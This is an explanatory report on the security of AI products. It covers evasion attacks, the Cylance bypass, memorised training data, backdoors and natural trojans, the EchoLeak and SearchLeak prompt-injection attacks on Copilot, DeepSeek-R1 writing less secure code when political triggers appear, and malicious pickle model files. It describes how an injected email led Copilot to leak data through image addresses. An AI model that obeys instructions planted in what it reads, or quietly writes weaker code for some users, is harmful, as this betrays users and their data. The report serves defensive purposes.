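The best-known evidence on practice is old. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about securing their machine-learning systems said they did not do so. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which does not match its results.) Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

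The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Interviewees named data poisoning ten times and backdoored models four times. Nobody named an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although ten of the organisations used machine learning hosted by outside providers. The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity and healthcare. It also included government bodies and other organisations that are not vendors in the usual sense, so it gives only a rough picture of companies that sell models.

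Research over the next three years found similar problems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the studies. Boenisch and colleagues found in 2021 that practitioners had little awareness of security threats because they put functionality first. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that awareness was limited by a lack of exposure to attacks on models and to the tools for studying them. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that organisations put more defences in place if they had faced threats or expected to become a target.

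Two newer publications provide little evidence on whether practice has changed. Kakkad and colleagues published a survey of 12 professionals in February 2026, but they recruited the participants in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference, but the sample is too small for these findings to be conclusive. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reviews earlier research and warns that practitioners who confuse machine-learning security with general IT security may overestimate their existing defences.

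All these studies rely on what people said about their own work. Interviewees may make their employers look good, or may not know what other teams do. Outside checks avoid this problem but cover only what vendors make public. In the study of AI vendors' policies mentioned earlier, more than a third of the vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Setting one up is among the easiest measures in the guidance, so the lack of one is a reason to doubt that a vendor has taken the harder ones.

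The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores large developers on how much they disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed especially little about training data, for which ETSI wants the most detailed records. The index measures openness, so a developer with a low score could still have good security that outsiders cannot see.

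Larger organisations tend to do more to protect their models. In 2020 only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to this work, and all six were large companies or government bodies. The largest model developers now have teams that attack their own models, and they publish the results. These results are still mostly self-reported, and customers can rarely repeat the tests under the same conditions. Small application vendors tend to publish less and can do less, because somebody else trained the model they sell.

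Guidance on securing models has improved, but it is less clear whether practice has. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a searchable catalogue of attacks on models, and ETSI now refers developers to one, called ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE. None of the later studies put the 2020 questions to a comparable group, so they cannot show whether more than 3 in 25 organisations now secure their models.

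### Why security earns vendors so little

A common explanation is that buyers cannot tell how secure a product is, so they do not pay for security. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using the used-car market, and Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied it to computer security in 2001.

Suppose a secure version of the hospital app costs the vendor £80,000 per customer and an insecure version costs £50,000. If hospitals could tell them apart, they would pay up to £100,000 for the secure app and £60,000 for the insecure one. They can't, so if they believe half the apps on the market are secure, they will pay at most the average, £80,000. At that price, vendors of the secure app only break even, while vendors of the insecure one make £30,000 per customer. Some careful vendors switch to selling the insecure version or leave the market. Once hospitals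 think only a quarter of the apps are secure, they will pay at most £70,000, which doesn't cover the vendor's cost for a secure app. Eventually only insecure apps are left, and each sale gives the hospital and vendor a combined gain of £10,000 instead of the £20,000 a secure app would have given them.

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who distrust the seller, some of the people whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed took security for granted. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits had already withstood attacks, and one customer of a hosted service expected the provider to supply robust models. Buyers who think every product is secure won't pay extra for security either, so vendors have just as little reason to invest in it. But evidence from the vendor will help only distrustful buyers, because trusting buyers don't know to ask for it.

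Conventional software vendors have invested in security when failures were too public to ignore. In 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix security bugs, and the effort grew into a development process that many other companies adopted. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, report that known vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Customers could notice the worm without reading any code, but a model that occasionally leaks a record or favours one company may never attract that much attention.

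Powerful buyers can also demand evidence. Kaspersky and Huawei, whose products several governments distrusted, opened centres where visitors could inspect their source code. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software suppliers that they followed NIST's secure development practices. It withdrew this general requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency. A small company has no comparable bargaining power, and it would learn little from inspecting a model's weights.

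Persuasion has also had some success. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that two former officials of the US cybersecurity agency helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. However, a careless vendor can sign a pledge as easily as a careful one, so the signature does not help a buyer tell them apart. The economic explanation fits best when the buyer is small and the fault is hard to notice, as in many purchases of machine-learning products.

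### Legal duties on vendors

The law can require vendors to invest in security even when customers will not pay for it. Article 15 of the AI Act is the European Union provision that deals most directly with weaknesses in models. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, vendors must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs crafted to mislead the model.

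The EU has postponed Article 15, which was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other duties already apply, including some under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices.

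| Duty under EU law | Vendors it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Developers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 |
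| Design products securely, supply security updates and accept vulnerability reports | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 December 2027 |
| Meet Article 15 | Vendors of stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet Article 15 | Vendors of high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on large developers, who have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A company that adapts such a model can also take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, it counts as the developer of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. By Cursor's own figures, training Composer 2 took roughly three times as much computation as training Kimi, which is well over the threshold, though the duties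 apply only if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model. The firm that fine-tunes a model on hospital data would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

Smaller vendors are more likely to come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a vendor to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. An application that contains a model is clearly software, but it is less clear whether a file of weights alone is. The act generally excludes services that run entirely on the vendor's machines, unless they support a product that the customer installs or uses, so many hosted models fall outside it. If those models are neither high-risk nor general-purpose, Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to them in 2027 or 2028 either, and a buyer who wants secure development will have to negotiate it in the contract.

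## Weaknesses that nobody planted

A vendor could follow all the guidance on secure development and still sell a model that attackers can exploit, because some weaknesses arise from ordinary training on data that nobody has tampered with. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges. A model may also memorise parts of its training data and disclose them to strangers. Or it may learn a shortcut that an attacker can exploit, such as judging a photograph by its background. Prompt injection is another such weakness, since nobody deliberately trains a language model to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

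### How evasion works

A malware detector might describe each program file with two numbers, called features. The first, a, counts commands that criminals often use, such as those that encrypt many documents at once. The second, b, counts phrases that are common in harmless commercial software. Training has produced the formula s = 1.0a − 0.5b − 2, and the detector blocks any file with a score s above 0. Such a score corresponds to a malware probability above 50 per cent, by the same conversion used for the spam filter.

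A piece of ransomware with six suspicious commands and no harmless phrases scores 4, which corresponds to a malware probability of 98 per cent. The attacker cannot remove the commands without breaking the ransomware, but can easily add text that the program never uses. Each harmless phrase lowers the score by 0.5. Adding nine of them brings the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38 per cent, so the detector lets the file through, and the ransomware still works as before.

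Training correctly gave weight to harmless phrases because they occurred mostly in harmless software. The detector can therefore be highly accurate on files that nobody has altered to deceive it.

When a model has more features, an attacker can change each one by less. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker can shift the score by about 150 by moving every number just 1, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This is how the school bus described earlier can be misclassified as an ostrich. Large models are not linear, but many behave almost linearly when the changes are small, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to move each number.

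Keeping the weights secret slows the attack. An attacker can buy the detector, submit altered copies of a file and watch the results. If the product shows its score, and adding a phrase lowers that score from 4 to 3.5, the attacker learns that the phrase has a weight of −0.5. If the product shows only a verdict, the attacker needs more attempts.

### The Cylance antivirus bypass

Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security firm, found almost the same weakness in Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus program that companies were already using. The program used a neural network, a model that calculates its output in several layers, to separate malicious files from harmless ones. On 18 July 2019, the firm published a way to get known malware past the program.

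Skylight's researchers studied how the product turned files into features and found that it strongly favoured one popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the product kept blocking them by mistake. The programmers had not meant to help malware, but the researchers exploited this preference by adding text from the game to the end of malicious files. The researchers report in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that this worked for all of the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

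Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal" and put the success rate at 50 per cent, based on internal tests. The main independent account is *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), from the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities. It gives the reported rate as about 85 per cent and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The method worked without rewriting the malware, so unskilled criminals could use it too.

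*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Cylance still released a patch within three days, and products connected to its services installed it automatically. The company added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, trained the model to notice when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then declared the vulnerability "fully remediated".

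The CERT Coordination Center doubted this. It expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this view on successful attacks on similar models in other fields, such as face recognition. It had not tested the patched product and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Cylance may therefore have fixed more than CERT feared, but nobody outside the company could check the claim that the problem was "fully remediated".

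A buyer would have noticed very little before July 2019. The product could still catch ordinary malware, so a trial with well-known malicious files would have been reassuring. A more suspicious buyer could have added text from popular programs to those files and scanned them again, but would have needed luck to pick the game whose text exposed the flaw. Skylight found it by reverse-engineering the product. After the disclosure, a buyer could at least check that every computer had connected to Cylance since 21 July, because any that hadn't still had the old model. The CERT Coordination Center also advised companies to scan files elsewhere, such as on the mail server, and told developers of security products to keep using conventional detection rules alongside machine learning.

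### Memorised training data

A model can work correctly and still reveal private information. Suppose the firm that sells the hospital app fine-tunes its language model on letters that contain a patient's name and ten-digit phone number. A model that was not trained on the number has a one-in-ten chance of producing each digit correctly and a one-in-ten-billion chance of producing them all. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 90 per cent, the model will complete the number about 35 per cent of the time when someone types the words that came before it. The output looks the same as an invented number, so most users would not recognise the leak.

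In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had memorised some of its training data. They generated large amounts of text with the model and picked out passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. This recovered more than 600 pieces of training data, including people's names and contact details. Models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the data, so developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, although a model can still memorise a rare passage.

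An attacker who already has someone's record can try to find out whether it was part of the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was included. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, knowing that the record was included would reveal the person's diagnosis.

Such leaks can harm buyers in two ways. A base model may reproduce data that its developer collected from strangers, which the buyer's product then displays. A buyer that pays for fine-tuning on its contracts or customer files may also expose those documents to everyone who can use the finished model. Deleting the documents from the vendor's storage afterwards does not remove what the weights have retained. The safest course is to leave out of the training data anything the model's users are not allowed to see.

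### Learned shortcuts and natural trojans

Training strengthens any pattern that helps a model give the right answer, whether or not the pattern makes sense. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model may treat a pitch as evidence of a school. It would then mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise its base.

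The researchers looked for such patterns in a real model, which they had fine-tuned on a large collection of satellite images. The model identified the type of site correctly 67 per cent of the time. For each type, they compared the error rates of different groups of images, such as those taken at different hours. Suppose the model misjudges 60 of 200 military sites photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning (30 per cent) and 200 of 2,000 photographed at other times (10 per cent). That gap of 20 percentage points is more than eight times the gap of about 2.4 points that chance would typically produce with samples of that size.

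In the real data, the gap for military sites between 8 and 9 o'clock was 14 times what chance would typically produce. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the figure somewhat, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. It is less clear that the hour itself caused the gap. Satellites photograph different regions at different times, so the hour may reflect the type of landscape, whereas the researchers assumed that such attributes were independent.

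Their work was part of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. TrojAI's main purpose was to detect backdoors, known in the programme as trojans. The organisers trained some models with backdoors and some without, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. One possible reason is that these models had "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that resemble planted ones.

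Reese and colleagues looked for features that the misjudged models shared. Many had undergone more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on crafted inputs so that it resists evasion. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 available datasets, a set of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round. The detectors may have performed poorly on unusual models, so a false alarm alone does not prove that a model has an exploitable weakness.

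A more direct experiment used models that recognise traffic signs. Some had been poisoned so that a small coloured shape on a sign made the model mistake that sign for another. The researchers tried to make patches that had the same effect on clean and poisoned models. They varied the patches' size and placed them either on the sign or in the background.

Some patches also worked on clean models. A large patch in the background was consistently effective, apparently because the model treated it as the main sign in the picture. Smaller patches were less reliable. Except for those that reproduced a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Small patches of random noise or pictures of unfamiliar signs had little effect, though plain black patches on the sign sometimes worked. An accidental weakness usually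 takes effort to find and works less well than a backdoor, but an attacker may not need it to work every time.

These results come from image models. The programme's chapter on natural trojans in language models gives possible examples, such as a phrase that brings out a prejudice the model absorbed from its data. But its experiments test how language models respond to planted triggers, with one clean model for comparison, so they do not show how common natural trojans are.

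### EchoLeak and what Microsoft repaired

In the products described so far, the harm was a wrong or indiscreet answer. Prompt injection can do more damage when the vendor connects a model to a company's files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents, was vulnerable to this kind of attack. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak.

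*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts, without repeating it. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's application automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything and might have seen only a broken image.

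Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack, but each of its defences had a gap. A classifier designed to detect injected instructions did not flag the politely worded email. A filter removed links from Copilot's answers but did not cover one way of writing them. The application loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere on the internet.

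Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It said customers did not need to do anything and that it had seen no evidence of real attacks. The known repairs changed the software around the model. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations. They report no retraining of the model, though Microsoft may have changed it without announcing it.

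Repairing the system around the model fits Microsoft's stated policy. Microsoft (2025) calls this type of prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and does not count on blocking every attempt. It uses ordinary code to close known routes for data to escape, because such code works every time, while a classifier only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The weakness is that somebody has to think of every route. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and traces them to the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out.

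Copilot soon had the same problem again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that the security company's researchers discovered. This time the victim had to click on a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request that told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Email titles can be valuable because some contain login codes.

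Microsoft had a safeguard that made images in Copilot's answers harmless, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Once again, an approved Microsoft service passed the data on. Varonis classifies two of the three flaws as familiar types of web vulnerability and says the attack needed all three. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and patched it.

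*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attacks in December 2026, together called ReLeak. The series suggests that the earlier repairs blocked particular routes, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Customers could not repair the model or the filters, but they could limit the damage by using Microsoft's controls to block Copilot's access to sensitive files.

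### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Nobody suspects Microsoft of intending EchoLeak. Intent is harder to rule out when a weakness matches the interests of a government that regulates the developer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that can write software. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details in a request affected the security of the code the model wrote.

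CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the standing instruction. One version might tell the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, while another mentioned no customer or place. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A separate language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers.

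DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the instruction had no political or other additions, and in 27.2 per cent when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent. Most of the code still had no severe flaws.

The Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the usual rate would give. If the comparison figure is also based on 250 answers, chance alone should produce a gap that large in one or two of the other 120 versions. The overall pattern is more convincing because references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure, and these subjects are obviously related.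 Independent researchers would still need to repeat the test with human reviewers, especially since CrowdStrike sells protection for AI systems.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site with an administration page that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A comparable request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

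DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its visible reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to respect "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general. In other models, researchers have seen narrow training change unrelated behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. The code the model saw alongside these words in training may also have happened to be worse. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause.

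### Whether intent matters to the buyer

A model's behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a weakness was deliberate. Sabotaged training data, a clumsy attempt at political control or a collection of poor code could each produce a model that writes vulnerable software for Tibetan customers. Sabotage is less plausible here because TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time, whereas the Tibet instruction raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 8 percentage points and several related words had similar effects. A side effect of political training would look like this, but a saboteur might also choose a weak and scattered effect to avoid suspicion. Training records and the developers' messages would be much better evidence, but buyers seldom see either.

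An attacker can break into a badly written payment system whether or not anyone meant it to be weak. A company considering generated code therefore needs the same protection either way, such as a security review of all of that code. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks would not include the buyer's own customers and locations.

Intent matters more for what the buyer does next. An honest vendor has reason to help investigate and fix an accidental flaw, while a dishonest one may hide others. An accidental weakness is also more likely to be one of several related weaknesses that testers can look for, as with the related words in the CrowdStrike study. Intent may also affect the buyer's legal claims. A buyer that cannot establish the cause should not accuse the vendor of sabotage, but it also has no reason to assume that the flaw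 is the only one.

### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

Products from different vendors can share a weakness because they share a base model. Suppose two companies fine-tune the malware detector described earlier, which had weights of 1.0 for suspicious commands and −0.5 for harmless phrases. The first company's weights become 1.1 and −0.45, the second's become 0.9 and −0.55, and both keep the starting number of −2. The ransomware with six suspicious commands needs eight harmless phrases to get past the original detector, 11 for the first company's product and seven for the second's, so an attacker who adds 11 phrases gets past all three.

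The attacker does not need access to either product to prepare this file. If the base model has open weights, the attacker can download it, develop the file privately and then try it on products that probably use that model. The attack may fail, because fine-tuning can weaken an inherited flaw as well as strengthen it. Testing the base model can therefore reveal possible flaws in the finished product, but it does not replace testing the product itself.

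A model can also pick up a weakness from a model that is not its base. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, made by training Llama, an American open-weight model, on answers from the full DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike reports that the smaller model showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. A buyer who asked only which base model was used would have heard "Llama" and might have thought the DeepSeek findings irrelevant. A direct comparison with the original Llama would make the evidence stronger. CrowdStrike does not name the two Western models whose results it presents, so readers cannot tell whether Llama was one of them.

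Shared weaknesses also undermine the usual advice to add a second layer of protection. If two malware detectors each miss 10 per cent of crafted files and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the files will get past both. If the detectors come from the same base model and miss the same files, 10 per cent will get through, and the buyer will have paid for a second detector that adds no protection against crafted files.

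## Malicious model files and what a signature proves

A downloaded model can harm a buyer before it is used, because some model files contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens them. The weaknesses described so far are accidental, but someone has to put this code in the file on purpose, so buyers need to check who supplied it.

### How loading a model can run code

While a model is in use, its weights and settings are in the computer's working memory. To share the model, the developer's software writes them to a file, a step called serialisation, and the buyer's software rebuilds the model from that file. Many developers use pickle, a format built into Python, the main programming language for machine learning.

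A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved Python object. For the spam filter described earlier, the instructions might be to create an empty list, put 5,001 numbers in it, find the code that defines a spam filter, and call that code with the list. Pickle can save almost anything a Python program works with because its instructions can import and call almost any function on the computer.

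An attacker can use the same freedom to make a file that imports a function for running operating system commands, then calls it with a command that copies the user's passwords to another machine. The command runs during loading, with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. The file's other instructions can still rebuild a working spam filter, so the buyer may notice nothing.

### What safer formats change

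A weights-only format stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run. A file in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, begins with a short description of its contents, such as "5,001 numbers of four bytes each". The rest of the file is the numbers, which take up 20,004 bytes in this example. The loading program copies them into memory, and the format has no way to encode a function call.

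To classify an email, the buyer needs, besides the weights, the program that adds them up and turns the sum into a probability. For most models this program is part of a widely used library, but the publisher of an unusual model may supply its own code, which the buyer's computer runs if someone sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that weights-only files therefore shift the problem of trust to code that arrives separately. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* goes too far in presenting safetensors as reassurance that a model is safe, since the format does not affect what the model learned.

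| Format or setting | What the file contains | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Instructions for rebuilding almost anything | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with the weights-only setting of PyTorch, a popular library | Instructions limited to numbers and simple data | Only through a flaw in the library |
| Safetensors | Numbers and a short description | Only through a flaw in the library |
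| Keras file, with the library's "safe mode" on | Weights and a description of the model's structure | The developers try to prevent it, but researchers have found ways |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and the calculations to perform with them | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | Weights and calculations from a fixed list | Unlikely |

The Keras entry shows how a configuration file can be dangerous. Keras, a library for building models, stores a model's structure as plain text that names each layer. Digregorio and colleagues found that the library looked up whatever function the text named and ran it during loading, with too few checks. The developers then restricted the lookup to trusted code, most of it from Keras itself. The researchers got past the new check using Keras's own functions, one of which switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for an older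 file format but ignored it without warning.

The researchers discovered three more flaws in Skops, a library advertised as providing secure model files, bringing the total to six. Each flaw allowed a file to run any code the attacker chose. All six received CVE identifiers because they were flaws in ordinary libraries, and updating the libraries fixes them. Google's security team nevertheless told the researchers that it did not consider Keras's safe mode a reliable security boundary, and that "models are code".

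Users seem to trust such settings more than Google does. The researchers showed short loading programs to a small sample of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, without mentioning that the survey was about security. Turning on safe mode raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of participants who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8.

### How common unsafe files are

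*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 per cent), including repositories belonging to OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A pickle file is not necessarily malicious. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of the files and labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers read the instructions in all 21 files labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures, and were flagged because they used a general-purpose function that attackers also use. The researchers also found nothing malicious in another 685 pickle files that had no scan result. They did not read the files labelled safe or needing caution, so some of those could be malicious.

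Counts from security companies can make the threat seem larger than it is. By April 2025 Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, had reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. The two figures come from different periods and methods, but they suggest that most flagged files are not attacks.

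Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced how far 16,977 flagged models had spread. They searched for the models' names on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and found 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in 5,040 projects. Developers had also fine-tuned 419 other models from flagged ones. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and had 24 descendants, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

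These numbers measure exposure and are weak evidence of how many computers ran malicious code. A model's name in a project does not prove that anyone loaded the model, and the most common name belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. An unknown number of the flags are also false alarms.

The way developers used the models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 program files that used flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where a model came from or whether it had changed. They also found 261 places where the code left out or disabled an available safeguard. Some of these are less dangerous than they look, because PyTorch has turned on its weights-only setting by default since version 2.6, so code that omits the setting is protected if it runs on version 2.6 or later.

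### What scanners miss

A typical scanner reads a pickle file without running it and checks the functions named in the file against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. The same function can serve an attack or rebuild a harmless model, so its name alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious. Of the harmless files that each scanner could read in Qin and colleagues' first test, PickleScan flagged 25.4 per cent and Fickling 99.6 per cent. ModelScan flagged only 4.2 per cent, but it failed to read about 30 per cent of the files in the test. A security team that gets hundreds of false alarms may well start to ignore them.

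Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows what a file does with each function and has a language model judge the result. It flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless files and missed none of 92 malicious ones, but the malicious files used techniques the researchers already knew about. Even for attacks of the same kind, a scanner that misses 1 per cent of them would have about a 40 per cent chance of catching all 92.

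Attackers evade scanners mainly by packaging the code so that the scanner misses it but the loading library still finds it, or by using a technique for which the scanner has no rule yet. To see how well scanners keep up, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded attacks based on their six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face combines the verdicts of four scanners and displays the most severe one. It labelled three of the attacks unsafe and two safe, and the sixth never received a final label. None of the scanners supported the file format of the two "safe" attacks, so the label meant only that no scanner had flagged them. A harmless Keras model with a custom layer was also labelled unsafe.

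The same research group later built a tool that runs each model and reports any action on the computer that the model's current task does not call for (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*). For example, a model that sorts photographs has no obvious reason to start another program or contact a stranger's server. The tool can also catch malicious code that waits until after loading to run. In the group's own tests, which included 77,974 real models and 31 demonstration attacks, it missed no attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It detects only harm to the computer, so a model that gives sabotaged answers would pass.

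### How a signature works

Another approach is to accept files only from publishers the buyer has reason to trust. The buyer then needs a way to confirm that a file has not changed since its release (integrity) and that it came from the publisher it names (authenticity). A digital signature can establish both, but it covers only a small part of provenance, which is the record of where a model and its data came from and who changed them.

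Suppose the vendor of the hospital app releases a folder with the weights, a configuration file and a template for arranging the transcript. A program calculates a hash of each file, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same hash. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the file's size, and changing one weight alters about half of those bits. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the vendor signs the hash, which is much quicker than processing the whole model again.

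To sign, the vendor needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. An older method called RSA can be shown with very small numbers. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the file's hash is 4. The vendor calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. The buyer calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the buyer's own copy, so the signature is valid. If an attacker had altered the file and its hash were now 5, the numbers would not match, and the attacker could not produce a valid new signature without the private key. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key from the public one, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

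The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a standard for signing models in this way. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a July 2025 announcement that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its catalogue. Signing is useless if nobody checks the signature, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing this check when a model is downloaded is still a manual task. The buyer also has to get the public key from somewhere an attacker does not control, such as the contract. Otherwise the attacker could supply a malicious file with a valid signature and the matching public key.

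### Three attacks on a signed model

If an intruder breaks into the site that distributes the hospital app and replaces the weights, a buyer who checks the signature will calculate the hashes, find that one does not match, and reject the file. The same check would catch accidental damage.

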